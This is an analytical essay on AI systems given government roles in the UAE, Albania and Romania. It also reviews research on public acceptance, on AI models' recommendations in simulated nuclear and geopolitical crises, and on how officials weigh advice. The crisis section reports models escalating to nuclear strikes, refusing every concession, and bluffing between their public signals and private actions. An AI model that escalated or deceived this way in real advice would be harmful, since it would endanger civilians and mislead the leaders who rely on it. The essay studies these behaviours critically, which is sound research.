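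The September announcement also leaves out who built the Advisor, who tests it, and whether a minister who rejects a recommendation has to give reasons. The descriptions of the system come from the government and from media that repeat its statements, and there seems to be no independent account of it in use. *Emirati experts* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, quotes participants in a government training programme who said the Advisor would not replace ministers' judgement. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, who supports the project, added that AI's growing role needs clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability. The government has disclosed least about these subjects.

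Claims about the system can also become exaggerated as they are repeated. Middle East AI News, a newsletter written with the help of AI, describes a 2025 project that aimed to speed up the drafting of laws by up to 70%. Elsewhere, the same article presents the 70% as a result the project achieved.

If the Advisor works as described, it could gain considerable authority even without a vote. Its recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources", which should reduce the risk of invented facts. But whoever approves that set can influence every recommendation.

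The Advisor also serves two bodies that are supposed to review the same proposals. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The council examines policies and laws and makes recommendations to the Cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. If the council and the Cabinet each missed 20% of serious flaws and checked independently, 4% of flaws would get past both. If both relied on the same AI analysis, which also missed 20%, and did no checking of their own, 20% would get past both and the second review would add nothing.

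Ministers will be under pressure to move quickly. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports on a strategy approved on 25 November, which aims to use agentic AI in half of government operations. It also aims to cut the time it takes to carry out operations and develop strategies by at least 50%, and to improve "the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%". An official who has to meet both of these targets can prove that a policy was quick much more easily than that it was good, because time is easy to measure and the 90% target means little without a definition. If 80% of outputs are accurate now, accuracy can't rise by 90%, though the government could try to cut errors by 90%, from 20% of outputs to 2%.

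Outsiders have few ways to find out how an AI system performs in an official post in the United Arab Emirates. The country's parliament, the Federal National Council, is mainly consultative, and the rulers of the seven emirates appoint half its members. Albania's government has also made large claims for its AI system, but journalists, prosecutors and judges there have been able to test some of them.

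### What Albania promised and what it built

Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians request official documents. By that September, it had handled 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents bore its digital seal, according to government figures quoted in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The service was fairly busy, but helping someone find a certificate is much simpler than judging which company should build a road.

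On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the AI system Diella as the member of his new government in charge of public procurement. He said it would help make Albania a country where public tenders are "100% free of corruption", according to *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. A week later, as parliament approved the government, two large screens showed a recorded speech in which Diella's avatar, in traditional Albanian dress, promised decisions free of favouritism, nepotism and corruption.

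Rama's reasoning had some merit, since software has no relatives to favour. In remarks quoted by the newspaper Koha, he called Albania "a country of cousins", where it is hard for officials to be completely fair. But the people who choose the software's data and write its rules have relatives too, and could still favour them.

The promotion changed Diella's title much more than its abilities. In von Rechenberg's report for German public television, *Korruptionsbekämpfung per KI?*, Denisa Kele, who teaches computing in Tirana, said a student could have built the original chatbot. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice the government used for the avatar, sued in April 2026, arguing that she had agreed to represent an assistant, not a minister.

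In September 2026 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that the project "is still in development" and that officials had barely finished its technical specifications. The Spanish news agency EFE described these findings in an article carried by ABC Color.

Rama has since given a similar account. Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* reports him saying that local experts had written 450 pages of specifications and that the World Bank had approved them. He admitted that people might think Diella was asleep, but said "Diella does not sleep". On 17 November 2026, fourteen months after the appointment, he told an audience of officials that the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. His economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj,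 hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a page from MIA, the government's information agency.

The current plan is more modest than the original promise. MIA's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reproduces Rama's November speech. Diella would collect information about each bidder from more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to gather certificates from different offices. It would also oversee the drafting of specifications, the calculation of maximum prices and the evaluation of bids. In its introduction to the speech, the agency adds that humans will still make the decisions.

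Fetching certificates is a sensible job for software, because a company can easily show that a register entry is wrong. Evaluating bids is harder to check, because two competent engineers can disagree about which design is better. An official who sees that the software has ranked one design first may also hesitate to choose the other.

In the same speech, Rama defended Albania's record, saying that procurement procedures without competition had fallen from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year. Even if these figures are right, Diella can't have caused the improvement, because nobody had built the system that was supposed to let it handle tenders. A reform of human institutions seems to have moved more authority than Diella's appointment did. Rama says that ministries no longer run tenders and that a specialised state body, the Central Purchasing Operator, has taken on much of the work.

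The government still gives its software human names. On the day of Rama's speech, the public broadcaster announced that a second procurement assistant, "Gjoni", would soon operate alongside Diella (Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

### The investigation of Diella's makers

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed and runs Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. About three months after Diella became a minister, prosecutors accused AKSHI officials of taking bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. The agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy were placed under house arrest. According to EFE, the authorities have frozen more than €40 million in assets and suspended a senior Tirana police officer suspected of protecting the group.

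These are accusations, and EFE found no sign that anyone had used Diella itself to break the law. But Diella did not yet have a role in tenders for anyone to abuse. The investigation is still a reason to worry about who will control the finished system.

Kele argues that if people suspected of corruption program an AI minister, it could become a well-disguised tool for abuse. The easiest method would be to write requirements that favour one bidder, which would not involve tampering with how the software scores bids. If five companies wanted to build a government database, an official could require bidders to have completed three similar projects for the Albanian state, knowing that only one of them had. Diella could apply this rule consistently to all five, and the favoured company would still win. As with the prime minister's sanctions list, the important choice comes before anyone is asked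 for a decision. The software would also make the result look more neutral than if it came from a human minister with relatives to favour.

Tomi Kallashi, an IT expert in Tirana, told von Rechenberg that Albania would need public data and a record of decisions that nobody can alter. Such a record could reveal that someone had changed a score or added a requirement late. It would be less useful against a requirement that was unfair from the start, since outsiders would still have to recognise it as unfair. By August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) said that under Rama's plan Diella would "eventually" help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, which leaves time to decide who will inspect the system.

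### Who answers for Diella

Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) called Diella the world's first AI system to hold a cabinet-level role. Albania's Constitutional Court has since taken a different view of Diella's status, though it avoided the opposition's main question.

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the Democratic Party challenged parts of two presidential decrees from September 2025. The decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" of AI. The MPs argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry that the constitution does not provide for. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

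The court's grounds were mostly procedural. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) explains that the decrees dealt with one person, the prime minister, rather than setting general rules, so the court could not review them as it would a law. The MPs also could not bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they had not shown interference with their own powers. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* notes that the court never decided whether Diella's appointment was constitutional. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

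The majority reasoned that Diella is an AI platform with no legal personality and that nothing in the decrees made it a member of the Council of Ministers, so the constitutional rules about who may become a minister don't apply to it. The court added that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Responsibility for anything done through an AI system stays with the official or institution that holds the legal power to do it (24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026)). Institutions must also keep the system under human oversight and be able to suspend it if someone may have manipulated the data.

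Rama had said much the same to the United Nations General Assembly two weeks before the court's decision. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he said "no machine carries democratic legitimacy" and that a named person must be accountable for every public decision. This is close to his critics' position, but EFE reported the same month that the government had never designated a particular person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

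The court's principle helps, but it may be difficult to apply. Suppose the finished system wrongly gives a builder a low score and a purchasing official signs the contract with a competitor. The official must answer for the award because she holds the legal power, but she could reply that she had no means of inspecting the score. Rama, whom the decrees made responsible for the virtual minister's functioning, could reply that he awarded nothing, and AKSHI could say that it only maintained the software. The builder would know whom to sue but might not find out why he lost.

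The public may not notice that Diella is not legally a minister. Eight days after the court published its reasons, the public broadcaster still used the title "Minister Diella" in a headline (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*).

### Romania's honorary adviser

Romania's experiment came earlier and attracted less scrutiny. In March 2023, Prime Minister Nicolae Ciucă introduced ION, an AI system that he called his honorary adviser and the first of its kind in the world. Its name is *noi*, Romanian for "we", spelled backwards. According to the news site Telegraf, ION was supposed to automatically collect the opinions and complaints that Romanians post online so that the government could respond to them better.

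This gave ION a narrower job than the Emirati system, because it would report what people wanted without judging which policy was best. Even that is difficult from online posts. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 oppose a new road, and 60 of them complain online. Of the 900 who support it, only 45 post. Opponents then make up 57% of the people who post, although they are 10% of the town. A prime minister who read a summary of the posts might cancel a popular road. An opinion poll would serve him better, because pollsters choose whom to ask.

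Ciucă left office in June 2023 under a power-sharing deal between the governing parties. It is unclear what happened to ION after that, and the Romanian government does not seem to have identified any decision that ION changed.

### Titles and real authority

| System | Official description | What it does, as far as the public knows | Who has the legal power to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet AI Advisor, UAE | Adviser to the Cabinet | By the government's account, assesses proposals, makes recommendations and follows up on decisions | The Cabinet |
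| Diella, Albania | Minister of state for AI | Helps citizens use e-Albania, while its procurement system is unbuilt | The officials and institutions that award contracts |
| ION, Romania | Honorary adviser to the prime minister | Was meant to summarise opinions posted online | The prime minister and his government |

Diella has the grandest title of the three but no demonstrated authority over the tenders it was supposed to rid of corruption. The Emirati system has a lesser title but is more likely to influence policy, because every proposal before the Cabinet is supposed to pass through it. Ministers can ignore an avatar more easily than an impact assessment that all their colleagues have read.

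This comparison relies, however, on the description given by the Emirati government, which has reason to exaggerate because it wants to lead the world in AI. It would make the same announcements if ministers ignored the system. To learn whether the advice changes decisions, the Cabinet could ask ministers to record their view of a proposal before they read the recommendation, then compare that view with their final vote. It could also list the recommendations that ministers rejected. If they never rejected any, the advice might be excellent or nobody might be checking it, so someone would have to examine a sample of the proposals in detail.

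### Whether citizens accept AI in political decisions

Governments that give software an official title presumably expect the public to like it, or at least tolerate it. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), the communication researchers Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested this with 572 people in Germany. They compared EU decision-making by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, and by politicians and AI together. Participants judged whether citizens had a say in the decision (input legitimacy), whether the process was sound (throughput legitimacy) and whether the results would be good (output legitimacy).

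Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say, but they rated the process and results about the same for politicians with AI. They tended to regard AI alone as illegitimate. With only about 190 people per arrangement, the experiment could have missed a small difference between politicians with and without AI. Participants were also reacting to a description, with no contract or tax bill of their own at stake, and they answered before ChatGPT existed.

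Later researchers have mostly studied other decisions instead of repeating this experiment exactly. Haesevoets and colleagues (2024) ran three studies in Britain on AI in public-sector decisions and found that people wanted AI to have considerably less weight than human decision-makers, which fits the German result fairly well.

Lünich and Kieslich (2022) asked 1,602 Germans about a decision on who should get Covid-19 vaccines first. They varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, and whether it favoured teachers or prisoners. People considered the decision more legitimate when it favoured the group they preferred, and this effect was much the same whether a human or an algorithm decided. Albanians might judge Diella mainly by who wins the contracts.

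In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans supported reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. But someone who wanted fewer politicians could say yes without much liking the idea of an algorithm. When the same university asked in 2019 whether AI should make important decisions about running the country, only about a quarter of Europeans were in favour.

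Acceptance of AI also depends on the alternative. Starke and Lünich compared AI with EU politicians. An Albanian builder may instead compare it with an official he suspects of taking bribes, and so might accept it more readily. Approval would still not show that the software chooses better contractors.

The Emirati and Albanian governments both say that humans will keep the final decision. Participants in the German experiment found this kind of arrangement almost as acceptable as politicians deciding alone. But "politicians and AI together" covers both a minister who studies the evidence and overrules the software when it is wrong and one who signs whatever it recommends. The experiment does not show whether people would accept the second minister if they knew how he worked.

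## What AI models recommend in simulated international crises

The Emirati government has not published any of its AI adviser's recommendations, and the public knows Grok's answer to Donald Trump about Venezuela only from a paraphrase. Researchers therefore have to use invented crises to study what AI models recommend about war. Some run simulations in which models play rival leaders over many turns. Others build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, such as whether a country should blockade its neighbour, and count the models' answers. Answering benchmark questions is closer to an adviser's job, but only simulations show what happens after the other side responds.

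### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put language models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, according to a later summary by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Some began arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

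*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but how aggressive they were depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or only to give the team's decision. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds and preferences.

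### One turn of a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne of King's College London has since tested newer models in a longer game. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each rival six times and itself once. The models led two invented nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had the better nuclear forces and Beta had the bigger army.

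One game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows how a turn worked. Each side was told that its rival was trying to overthrow its government, and the game could last up to 20 turns. At the start of turn 19, each model wrote an assessment of the crisis, including how well its rival's actions had matched its words. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat on the previous turn but then used only conventional forces.

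Each model then forecast the other's next move. Gemini predicted an all-out conventional war, partly because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened. Finally, each model chose a public signal and a private action from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

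The program revealed both choices at once. It also simulated accidents by giving any nuclear action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than the player intended. On this turn, an accident turned GPT-5.2's limited strikes into an attack on Gemini's cities, and GPT-5.2 won.

Under the scoring rules, the side that chose the more escalatory action on each turn generally gained territory, with larger gains when the gap between the two sides' actions was larger. Threatening to destroy cities gained much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The victory conditions did not count civilian deaths. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers behind them, though they could see from earlier turns which side had gained territory.

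### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. In the table, each model has 14 appearances, counting its game against itself as two.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
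| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The first column may slightly overstate nuclear use because it appears to count every action above a certain level, including two options that are threats, not strikes. For the last column, the paper's main text explains that the accident rule caused both cases of all-out war by GPT-5.2, although some footnotes say the model chose it. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in a scenario that warned of an imminent enemy attack.

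None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when they were losing. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but the scoring makes it less surprising, because a concession handed territory to any rival that did something more aggressive. The same rule weakens his conclusion that GPT-5.2 lost games because its rivals exploited its restraint, since a cautious player was likely to lose even if its rival never noticed the caution.

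GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Its record against Claude also went from three losses to three wins. Payne suspects that OpenAI trained the model to avoid aggressive answers and that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome this training, but he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

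The scenarios with deadlines also differed in their stories from those without. The scenarios without a deadline concerned alliances and shifts in power. In one with a deadline, the models were briefed that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. The best evidence that deadlines mattered is that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games about a race for rare minerals, even though neither country's survival was at stake. A cleaner test would be to run the same scenario with and without the deadline.

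### Asking models for a recommendation

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and the AI data company Scale AI have built two benchmarks in which models recommend what a country should do. The first, described in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), has 400 scenarios written by experts, with 100 each on military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Putting different countries into the same scenarios produced 66,473 questions. In some of the escalation questions, the model chose among using force, threatening it and doing neither.

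Of seven models tested in simulated crises, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

These questions have no correct answers, so a more escalatory model is not necessarily a worse adviser. A model that always recommended doing nothing would look very safe on this test but would be useless to a country under attack. It is also hard to judge the differences in what models recommend to different countries, because a good human adviser would give Britain and Russia different advice too. The paper concludes that using off-the-shelf models for such decisions is risky without further testing and training. Scale AI sells such services, but the variation between models supports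 the conclusion.

The second benchmark, from August 2026, deals with nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. In an escalation scenario, the model advises a named nuclear power and has five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying the countries and adding extra sentences. They then gave each prompt to eight newer models, five times per model, and collected about 380,000 answers.

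ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% of its escalation answers. GLM, also Chinese, did so in 23%, nearly always choosing a threat rather than actual use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but it also recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9%.

The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. In one example, Llama recommended threatening conventional force in four answers and using it in the other. A prime minister who asked only once would not know whether the answer was typical. The researchers shuffled the options each time, so the order of the options may explain some of the disagreement.

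The advice also depended on the country. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, although the scenarios were otherwise the same. That could be sound strategy for a country with weak conventional forces, or it could reflect how people write about North Korea. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which from the benchmark. When they added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response, three models chose nuclear options more often. Like Payne's results for GPT-5.2, this suggests that alarming language can change a model's advice, though most models in the benchmark did not show the effect.

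### The Greenland game

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) tested whether a model's country of origin affects its behaviour, using a simulation based on Donald Trump's attempts to acquire Greenland. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, such as making an offer, applying economic pressure or appealing to an international body. The study counted four of the eight as escalation.

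The prompt's wording had a large effect. With a neutral prompt in English, 10.7% of actions were escalatory. The figure rose to 28.6% when the prompt presented American acquisition as a real possibility, and was 10.9% when it stressed international law and the Greenlanders' right to decide their own future. The acquisition wording increased escalation in all eight models, least in Claude Opus 4.7 and most in the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. An aide who adds a paragraph of background to a leader's question could therefore change the answer considerably without asking for anything different.

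Adl and Williams also report that the three Chinese models behaved differently from the five Western ones. The evidence for this is weaker than their statistical test implies, because the test treats more than 77,000 actions as separate pieces of evidence when the comparison involves only eight models. Much of the difference comes from Kimi and GLM, the two most escalatory models. DeepSeek, the third Chinese model, scored 0.207 on the study's index of escalation, lying and norm-breaking under the threatening prompt, between the French Mistral (0.206) and the American Grok (0.213). A government choosing a model would therefore learn more from testing it than from knowing which country it comes from.

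Adl and Williams have had to give up their main claim about language. They designed the game to run in English, Danish and Mandarin, and the raw results differed greatly between languages. But when they checked the records, they could not confirm that a real model had played any of the 1,043 games in Danish or Mandarin. Most of these games contained responses from a stand-in program, which typically answered in about two milliseconds, while a real model took about 24 seconds. Adl and Williams now call the language results exploratory and say the games need to be run again.

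The problem also affects the English sample, which the paper treats as reliable. That sample includes 317 games with stand-in responses and 70 uncertain ones, about 15% of the total. The paper still emphasises that only three models, playing the United States, acquired Greenland peacefully. This happened in 58 games, but 49 of those were in Danish or Mandarin. DeepSeek accounts for 32 of the 58, and at least 23 of these must be in Danish or Mandarin, for which there are no confirmed games. The paper concludes that a leader's choice of chatbot could determine whether he sees a peaceful option. That may be true, but these games are very poor evidence for it.

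Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

### What newer models have changed

The newer models play better. The models in the 2024 US–China game could not represent differences between individual players, while Payne's models tracked their rivals' statements and actions and used them to plan. Claude Sonnet 4's actions, for example, usually matched its announcements when the stakes were low, but often went further than its announcements once it escalated to the nuclear level.

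This greater skill has not made the models reliably more cautious. The rates from 2024 and 2026 are not comparable, because the scenarios, options and rules all changed. But large differences between models remain. In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of the eight models and found a significant difference on escalation in 27. They found no significant differences on whether a country should build nuclear weapons.

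A model family's results in one test may not hold in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the least escalatory models in the 2025 benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least escalatory in the Greenland game, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached the nuclear level more often than its rivals in Payne's game. These results do not contradict one another, because the versions and tasks differed. However, they mean that a government cannot rely on a test of last year's version or of a different task.

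### From a game to the Cabinet room

GPT-5.2 played a leader in Payne's game and advised one in the nuclear benchmark. It recommended nuclear use in at most 1.9% of its benchmark answers, but reached the level of nuclear use in 64% of its appearances in the game. Part of this gap arises because each game offers many chances for nuclear use. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 1.9% chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 26% of games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the opponent's behaviour and the harsher scenarios.

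A model playing a leader is also playing a character. Payne's briefing described Beta's leader as unpredictable, fond of dramatic gestures and "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini then used the last phrase to describe its own style. This suggests that Gemini had read its instructions, but it does not show that Gemini would advise a prime minister to behave this way. Bluffing was also part of the game, because the rules asked for a public signal and a private action that did not have to match. A model's bluffs in the game therefore do not show that it would deceive a leader it was advising.

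Payne anticipates the objection that he prompted the models to re-enact the Cold War. He replies that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently in the same scenarios. This is a good answer to the claim that the briefings fully determined the models' behavior, but the briefings and the scoring could still have made all three more aggressive than they would otherwise have been.

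The leading scenarios may be more realistic than they look. Real leaders also receive briefings that exaggerate the danger, as the Soviet leadership did when the KGB was collecting signs of a Western attack. An adviser should question a report that the enemy will strike within hours. In Payne's first-strike scenario, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. Because the scenario included an instruction to act decisively, the attack is weak evidence about Gemini's general character, but it is a good reason to test whether models challenge false intelligence before a government relies on them.

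The models' forecasts in the game may be more relevant to leaders than their moves, since leaders often ask advisers what the other side will do. Payne counts a forecast as accurate if it came within 50 points of the rival's actual choice on his scale. By this standard, Claude was right 66% of the time, GPT-5.2 59% and Gemini 51%. The standard is generous, because a guess of 50 would be correct for any conventional option, all of which lie between 3 and 100. The models also missed some of the most important moves. With two turns left in one game, Claude was winning comfortably and suggested that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking, but GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

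None of this shows that people would have done better. Payne calls the models' use of nuclear weapons "remarkably high" by historical standards, and suggests that the models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But he is comparing players in a game with leaders who could have died in a real war, and human players scored the same way might also have used nuclear weapons. Neither Payne nor Adl and Williams included human players, which Adl and Williams name as a limitation of their study.

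The benchmarks have a different weakness. They ask a model to pick one of five options, which a leader rarely asks of an adviser. Jensen and colleagues reply that they were not trying to reproduce how people use chatbots. Fixed options let them change one detail at a time, and military planners do give leaders a short list of choices. This defence is reasonable, but when researchers write the options, the test cannot show which ones a model would leave out if it wrote the list itself.

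Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear powers have said in some form that humans will stay in control of such decisions. He expects models to have more influence before a decision is made, for example by assessing whether a rival is likely to escalate. Whether the models' errors affected the decision would then depend on how much the people reading those assessments trusted them.

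These experiments cannot measure how leaders use AI advice, because none gave a human player advice from an AI model. Jensen and colleagues' 2025 benchmark lists experiments with people and machines working together as future research. A useful version would give every player the same advice but tell some that it came from a human expert.

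## Experiments on how officials weigh advice

Crisis simulations show what AI models recommend, but not whether officials would follow the advice. Political scientists and economists have studied how presidents, mayors and city departments respond to human advisers and to research findings. Other researchers have given people chatbot advice and measured what they did next, but almost all the participants were students or members of the public.

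### Hawks and doves in the White House

Presidents choose their own advisers and can ignore them, so an adviser's views might make no difference to policy. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, tested whether those views matter, using records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They first estimated how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was, meaning how readily that person would support the use of force. They trained a statistical model on a survey of foreign policy leaders and used it to predict each participant's hawkishness from details such as party and career.

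In a sample of 258 meetings, the presidents asked someone else for information, ideas or a recommendation in about a third of their remarks, and people disagreed in 64% of the meetings. The advice they received depended heavily on who was in the room. Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely than those at the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict in any given remark. Hawks also talked more about threats and violence, and doves more about diplomacy, so presidents heard different descriptions of a problem as well as different recommendations.

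Jost and colleagues then examined 950 decisions about adversaries, 702 of which were hostile in some way, from threats to the use of force. Presidents made more hostile decisions when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers allowed for the president's own outlook. This largely answers the objection that hawkish presidents hire hawks and would have made the same decisions alone. But the study was archival, and nobody assigned advisers to meetings at random. A president already inclined to attack may invite more generals. He can also shut out an adviser he disagrees with, as Lyndon Johnson did with his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, who opposed escalation in Vietnam in 1965.

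If AI advice works in a similar way, the large differences between models in crisis simulations would matter for policy. Presidents usually know which of their human advisers are hawks and can allow for it, but a chatbot has no party or career from which they could guess its leanings.

### Elected mayors and research findings

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian mayors, who are probably the nearest thing to heads of government that researchers have experimented on. The mayors are directly elected and have considerable personal power over local policy.

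In the first experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their municipality. Most then saw the result of a real study of such a programme and could revise their estimate. On average, they gave about a third of the weight to the study and two thirds to their first estimate. The study's share is the same measure as the weight of advice, and it is close to the 0.27 that Yaniv's students gave one another.

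Individual officials' reactions varied widely around the average. About 28% ignored the study, and 43% moved part of the way towards its figure. Another 13% moved past the figure, and 15% moved in the opposite direction. Older mayors tended to move less and university-educated ones more, though these comparisons were exploratory.

The officials were clearly interested in the research. Each had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could spend some of them to see a result. They offered 45 tickets on average, worth roughly $36. They offered about 9% more for large studies than for small ones, although the largest had 38 times as many participants as the smallest. Rough calculations in the paper suggest that the officials gave too little weight to sample size when they revised their estimates. A leader who reads a chatbot's summary of research may not see the sample sizes.

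The second experiment measured what mayors did. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited about half of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that letters reminding people to pay their taxes work. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality sent such letters. About 32% of municipalities in the control group did, and attending the session raised the figure by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation must have raised use by about 4 points on average among those invited.

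This is a large effect for a 45-minute session, but reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and mayors trusted the organisation that held the convention. The session may also have worked more by reminding mayors that unpaid taxes were a problem, or by implying a recommendation, than through the evidence. The paper acknowledges both possibilities.

### Why good evidence often goes unused

Officials can see strong evidence, believe it and still not act on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists. Most tested small changes to how a city communicated with its residents. Although the cities had helped produce this evidence, they later adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases.

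The strength of the evidence barely predicted which changes cities adopted. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent. Cities adopted 67% of those changes, but only 12% of the ones that needed a new message. A city has to find the money and staff to send a new letter, but an existing letter goes out automatically after it is reworded. By analogy, an AI system that adds its recommendations to papers ministers already receive, as the Emirati Cabinet's adviser is supposed to do, could have more influence than a better chatbot that ministers have to remember to open.

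Officials may also resist evidence because it contradicts their beliefs. In a single case, such as Boris Johnson's rejection of a short lockdown in September 2020, it is very hard to tell whether a leader is weighing the evidence or defending a preference. An experiment can separate the two by giving people with different views the same figures. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) did this in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, asking 954 Danish politicians to interpret information about public and private service providers. The politicians' existing attitudes biased their interpretations, and more evidence strengthened the bias.

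Hjort and colleagues found little sign of this among Brazilian officials, though their test was not very precise. The difference may be due to the topics studied. Privatisation divides parties, but few mayors' careers depend on a particular estimate of how nursery education affects test scores. Leaders probably accept unwelcome advice more easily on questions where they have not taken a public position.

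### Algorithms and civil servants

The simplest way to test for automation bias is to give people the same advice and change only its supposed source. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that did this with a hypothetical decision about staff. Some participants were told that a prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The participants were 605 members of the public in the first experiment, 904 in the second, and 1,345 civil servants in the third. In all three, participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert.

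Equal trust in the two sources is only partly reassuring, because participants may have trusted both more than was justified.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits what one already believes. Members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants were not, but they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants unusually alert to the danger of discrimination. If so, they could become more prone to selective adherence as memories of the scandal fade.

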